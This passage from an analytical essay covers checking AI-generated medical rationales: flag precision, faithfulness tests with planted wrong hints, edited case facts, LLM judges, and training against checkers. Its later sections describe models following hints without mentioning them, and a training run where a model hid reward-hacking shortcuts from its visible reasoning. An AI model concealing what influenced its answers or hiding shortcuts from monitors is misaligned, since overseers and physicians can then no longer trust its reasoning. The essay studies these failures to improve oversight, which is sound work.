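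Trimethoprim fits the dates best. If the knowledge base lacked that fact, the checker would probably accept the model's claim, as HyperCritic accepted a diagnosis of essential hypertension in a patient with a recent head injury.

The dates don't rule out spironolactone as a cause, though. Trimethoprim may have raised her potassium this far only because two other drugs and weak kidneys had already limited her ability to excrete it. If she had taken only one of trimethoprim and spironolactone, her potassium might have stayed below 6, so both can be causes. A checker that had to name a single cause would mark the model's claim as false, although it is closer to incomplete. The omission matters because a physician who followed the model's advice would stop spironolactone and leave her on trimethoprim.

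To test whether spironolactone influenced the model, a tester could replace it in the chart with a drug that has no effect on potassium. If the model then names trimethoprim as the cause, spironolactone influenced the answer. The tester could also delete the nurse's note. If the advice changes, the note influenced the answer even though the rationale didn't mention it. A model can give different answers to the same chart, so each version needs several runs.

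### What a flag is worth

A physician who sees a flag on a claim needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. HyperCritic's sensitivity of 0.74 and specificity of 0.88 can serve as an illustration. They measured how well the program's comments on blood pressure treatment matched a panel's views, so a checker of causal claims might do much better or worse. Here sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of right claims that it leaves alone. If *w* is the share of claims that are wrong, then the share of flags that are correct, or *precision*, is

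precision = 0.74*w* ÷ (0.74*w* + 0.12(1 − *w*))

For 1,000 claims, this gives:

| | 5% of claims wrong | 30% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 37 | 222 |
| Right claims flagged | 114 | 84 |
| Flags that are correct | 37 of 151 (25%) | 222 of 306 (73%) |
| Unflagged claims that are wrong | 13 of 849 (1.5%) | 78 of 694 (11%) |

The checker is the same in both columns. With the better model, three flags in four are false alarms, and physicians who learn this may start dismissing flags without reading them, as they do with drug alerts. With the worse model, most flags are correct, but an unflagged claim is much more likely to be wrong.

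For half the flags to be correct when 5 percent of claims are wrong, the false flags would have to fall from 114 to 37. That requires a specificity of about 0.96. Long rationales make the problem worse. If a rationale contains ten claims, all of them right, and the checker's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.88^10 = 0.72

or 72 percent.

### Removing evidence and planting hints

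Readers cannot tell from the text of a rationale whether it is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, recommends testing faithfulness with a separate experiment that changes the case, rather than scoring it from the output alone. Several groups have run such experiments on medical questions.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out the words quoted for one reason at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 percent of these removals changed the answer.

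This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, all of which point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A good physician would make the same diagnosis without knowing about the silver hair, but one who did know could still honestly give it as a reason. Removing one reason at a time shows whether the model needed that reason to reach its answer, but doesn't show whether the model used it.

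Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points in the three models, which suggests that removals did slightly more harm than good. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they compare the percentage of right answers that a removal made wrong with the percentage of wrong answers that it corrected. ChatGPT got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong, so correcting a few of them produced a high percentage.

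Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a sentence stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Claude chose that option 80 percent of the time, ChatGPT 74 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. An explanation that omits the hint hides the main reason for the choice, even though the model may have good grounds to trust a user who supplies the answer.

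Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of misleading hint on 8,627 questions. One was an invented medical claim that supported a wrong option. The other simply asserted that the option was correct. They tested a small DeepSeek model (R1-14B), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, a commercial model that doesn't show its full reasoning. They checked whether the model's reply mentioned the hint on a subset of 1,153 questions. The results, in percent, were:

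| Model | Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Reply omitted the evidence | Reply omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63 | 73 | 10 | 73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43 | 62 | 54 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 49 | 52 | 87 |

The bare assertion affected all three models more than the invented evidence did, and they mentioned it less often in their replies. The models still chose the asserted option in 61 to 88 percent of the replies that left out the assertion.

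The hint's effect depended heavily on its source. An assertion from an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points, one with no stated source by 53, and one from the patient by only 4. The model is thus protected against a patient's wrong guess but not against a colleague's wrong diagnosis, which physicians may copy from one note to the next until it looks like established history.

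The two open models left the hint out of their full reasoning only 2 to 19 percent of the time, far less often than they left it out of their replies. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 cases in which R1-14B had adopted the hint without mentioning it anywhere. They cut the reasoning off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 30 times, so any pull towards the wrong option had to come from the reasoning itself. The wrong option typically reached half of the answers about a third of the way through reasoning that invented evidence for it, but only nearly three quarters of the way through reasoning that asserted it.

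So the written reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The later rise after an assertion may mean little, because models may commit to an answer late anyway, and the experiment had no comparison with ordinary reasoning.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a second, weaker model look for answers influenced by something other than the medical evidence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean answers, this monitor caught 78 percent of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers when it read the full reasoning, but at most 32 percent for any of the three models when it read only the replies. If 5 percent of answers were misled, about 45 percent of its flags would be correct with the full reasoning and at most about 25 percent with replies alone. The 78 percent is probably optimistic, because the monitor's instructions described patterns that the researchers had found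 in the same data. Without those instructions, it caught 46 percent.

### Changing a fact in the case

A planted hint reveals an influence that the rationale leaves out. Changing a medical fact tests for the opposite problem, a rationale that cites evidence the model isn't using. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed facts in questions from four medical tests and checked whether the reasoning and the answer changed. They turned "mild" into "severe", "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or a child into an old person. In one example, they took a question about preventing acute mountain sickness and changed the condition to chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B kept reasoning about the acute form and gave the same drug.

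Across 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the results were as follows (the published figures imply the two cells marked "about"):

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 2.9% | about 7.6% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | about 16.6% | 72.9% |

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them, so an unchanged answer isn't a fault in itself. The reasoning is more worrying, because it mentioned the new fact in only about one case in ten. A model might take a fact into account without repeating it, but when another language model judged the reasoning by its meaning, the share of cases in which neither the answer nor the reasoning changed was almost the same, at 74.3 percent.

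Xu and colleagues then edited the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, and let the model continue from there. Accuracy hardly changed in most models. But the model still had the question, so it could have solved the problem afresh. Accuracy also changed little when the models answered without any written reasoning, with a median gap of 0.4 points among nine of them. Together, these tests suggest that the reasoning seldom determined the answer to these questions. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" but don't claim that it misleads, since an explanation written after the fact can still help a reader check an answer.

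The 72.9 percent comes mostly from small models that were already old in 2026, and two models fell far below it, at 51 and 26 percent. The researchers had kept only the answers from the study's three commercial models. Exam questions may also understate how much reasoning matters, because a model can often answer them immediately. A Google DeepMind team argues in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that when a model needs written reasoning to do a task, that reasoning has to contain the relevant information, though people may not be able to understand it. A difficult case, such as a patient with failing kidneys who takes six drugs, may require such reasoning, so these tests need repeating on cases of that kind.

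### Automated judges of medical reasoning

Experts can't read every rationale, so researchers increasingly use a language model to grade them. In the best recent results, the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between an automated grader and the majority vote of three physicians. Individual physicians averaged 0.81 against a reference based on their colleagues' votes.

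Agreement was best on calculations and worst on whether a model had applied the evidence properly, where the grader's kappa was 0.70 and the physicians' ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Judging how the evidence was applied comes closest to testing whether a causal claim holds for the patient. The paper doesn't treat the grader's higher kappa as an advantage, because the physicians often disagreed about the right verdict.

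Other judges did less well, and the choice of judge can change the result. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), no model matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, GPT-5 gave scores 15 points below the physicians', while Gemini matched their average. A hospital that switched from GPT-5 to Gemini as its judge could therefore see its model's score jump even though the model hadn't changed. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, GPT-5.1 as a strict judge had an average F1 of 0.76 against two groups of physicians, and a judge trained for the task reached 0.83.

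As with HyperCritic's panel, the physicians disagreed among themselves, which limits how closely a judge can agree with them and therefore what these figures can show. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that ten physicians graded models' answers. Each pair agreed on 84 percent of the answers on average, but the mean kappa was only 0.61.

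Results on one task are also weak evidence of how a judge will do on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88 for the quality of medical images but lower agreement on mental health. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends testing a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which seems right.

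Even perfect agreement between the automated judge and physicians would not test whether a rationale is faithful, because both read the same text. If the model named spironolactone as the cause only because of the nurse's note, both could approve a sensible explanation that had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Training against the checker

Once a checker can score rationales automatically, a developer may want to train a model to get better scores. This training may make the model's claims more accurate, but it may also make false claims harder to catch.

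Google saw the second effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report measured shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

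The model didn't seem to be taking fewer shortcuts, since features of its solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model went on discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop discussing shortcuts, but it is based on one small run and concerns shortcuts rather than medicine.

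A penalty for flagged causal claims could have a similar effect. The model in the potassium case might learn to look for trimethoprim. It might instead learn to write "high potassium, probably due to medication and kidney disease", which is true and hard to flag but doesn't help anyone decide which drug to stop. The flags would disappear in both cases. To tell the difference, a developer would have to count the checkable claims in each rationale and test separately whether the advice has improved.

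MedCEG carries a related risk because it rewards explanations that resemble a reference, and a model can learn to write these without basing its answers on them. Mu and colleagues showed that the explanations improved, but this doesn't show that they became more faithful.

Developers can also train on the reasoning without meaning to. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the written reasoning to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. A hospital that buys a model can't see this history and would have to ask the developer.

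Keeping the checker out of training removes the most direct pressure. Some pressure remains if a developer tries 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, since that version may have fewer flags only because its rationales are vague. It would be safer to keep a second checker that isn't used in training or in choosing between versions.

### What carries over from physicians, and what doesn't

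A language model is easier to check in several ways than the physicians whose records HyperCritic analyzed. It writes out its reasons at length, and a checker that uses a language model can process them.

The greatest advantage of testing a model rather than a physician is that a tester can rerun the model on an altered case. A physician who has seen the nurse's note can't forget it and decide again. Researchers could give the two versions of a chart to different physicians, but that would show only the note's average effect, not whether it influenced a particular decision. Reruns also take little work. Linzmayer and Elhadad collected 129,405 answers for their main comparison, while DiscovErr's test covered ten patients because three physicians had to read every record.

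The early checkers' results can mislead in the other direction, because nobody had trained the physicians to avoid those checkers' comments. The closest parallel to such training is payment. British practices recorded more exceptions when exceptions raised their income, and Israeli hospital managers got more of their appeals accepted over the years. But people adapt slowly and only partly, whereas training can fit a model to thousands of a checker's verdicts within days. A sensitivity measured before such training may not hold afterwards.

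A language model used as a checker may also share the errors of the model it checks, since both learned from much the same text. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and 30 of those repeat a mistake that is common in that text. If the checker makes the same mistake, it can flag at most the other 20, so its sensitivity can't exceed 0.40. Its overall agreement with physicians would still look high if it judged the 950 true claims well. A checker from another company might have learned the same mistake. A written fact with a source, such as the direction of a drug's effect on potassium, is a more independent check.

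A model's error about a drug can turn up in every hospital that uses the model, whereas a physician's affects only that physician's patients. But the model's error is easier to find, because a tester who suspects that a model is wrong about trimethoprim can write 50 cases about the drug in an afternoon. A random audit will usually miss a rare mistake by one physician.

### Building a checker for causal claims

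A checker should be able to return "cannot tell". In the potassium case, it can't rule out a salt substitute if nobody has asked the woman about one. TraumaTIQ filled such gaps charitably, which the checker should not do, but calling every unproved claim wrong would produce many false alarms.

In the earlier figures, with 5 percent of claims wrong, the checker raised 37 correct flags and 114 false ones, so 25 percent of its flags were correct. Suppose the record lacked a necessary fact for 7 of the correct flags and 70 of the false ones. If the checker returned "cannot tell" for those claims, it would raise 74 flags, of which 30 (41 percent) would be correct. It should also name the missing fact, such as the result of a second blood sample, so that someone can supply it. Its builders should report how often it returns "cannot tell", because a checker that rarely gives a verdict can have high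 precision and be of little use.

When a physician overrules a flag, the system should record the reason. A cardiologist might keep the woman on spironolactone and add a drug that binds potassium in the gut, because spironolactone has kept her out of the hospital. This exception to the advice doesn't make the fact about spironolactone wrong. If the form offers separate options for "the fact is wrong", "it doesn't apply to this patient" and "it applies, but something else matters more", the builders will know whether to correct the knowledge base. Reviewers should audit a sample of these reasons, as with exceptions to quality measures, since some will be mistaken.

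Every rule needs the dates of its evidence and its last review. A model's and a checker's results may differ only because one is based on newer evidence, and without dates a physician can't tell which. Each flag should also list the versions of the model and the checker that produced it, because an update to either can change the result. Testing the checker every week on a few claims it should flag would probably reveal a fault like the one in the amiodarone reminder, which dates would not.

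Finally, the builders should report precision separately for each type of claim. Suppose reviewers judge 200 flags:

| Type of claim | Flags | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medical fact | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Cause in this patient | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| Prediction about treatment | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 104 | 52% |

The overall figure of 52 percent does not fit any of the three types. A hospital with these results could show physicians the flags on general facts immediately and have a pharmacist review the others first. Reviewers should also judge a random sample of unflagged claims to estimate how many wrong claims the checker misses.

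Faithfulness needs a separate report, because rerunning a model on altered cases measures its general habits better than the faithfulness of a single sentence. The hospital could publish how often the model follows a planted wrong hint and how often it mentions the hint. It could repeat the test whenever the developer releases a new version.
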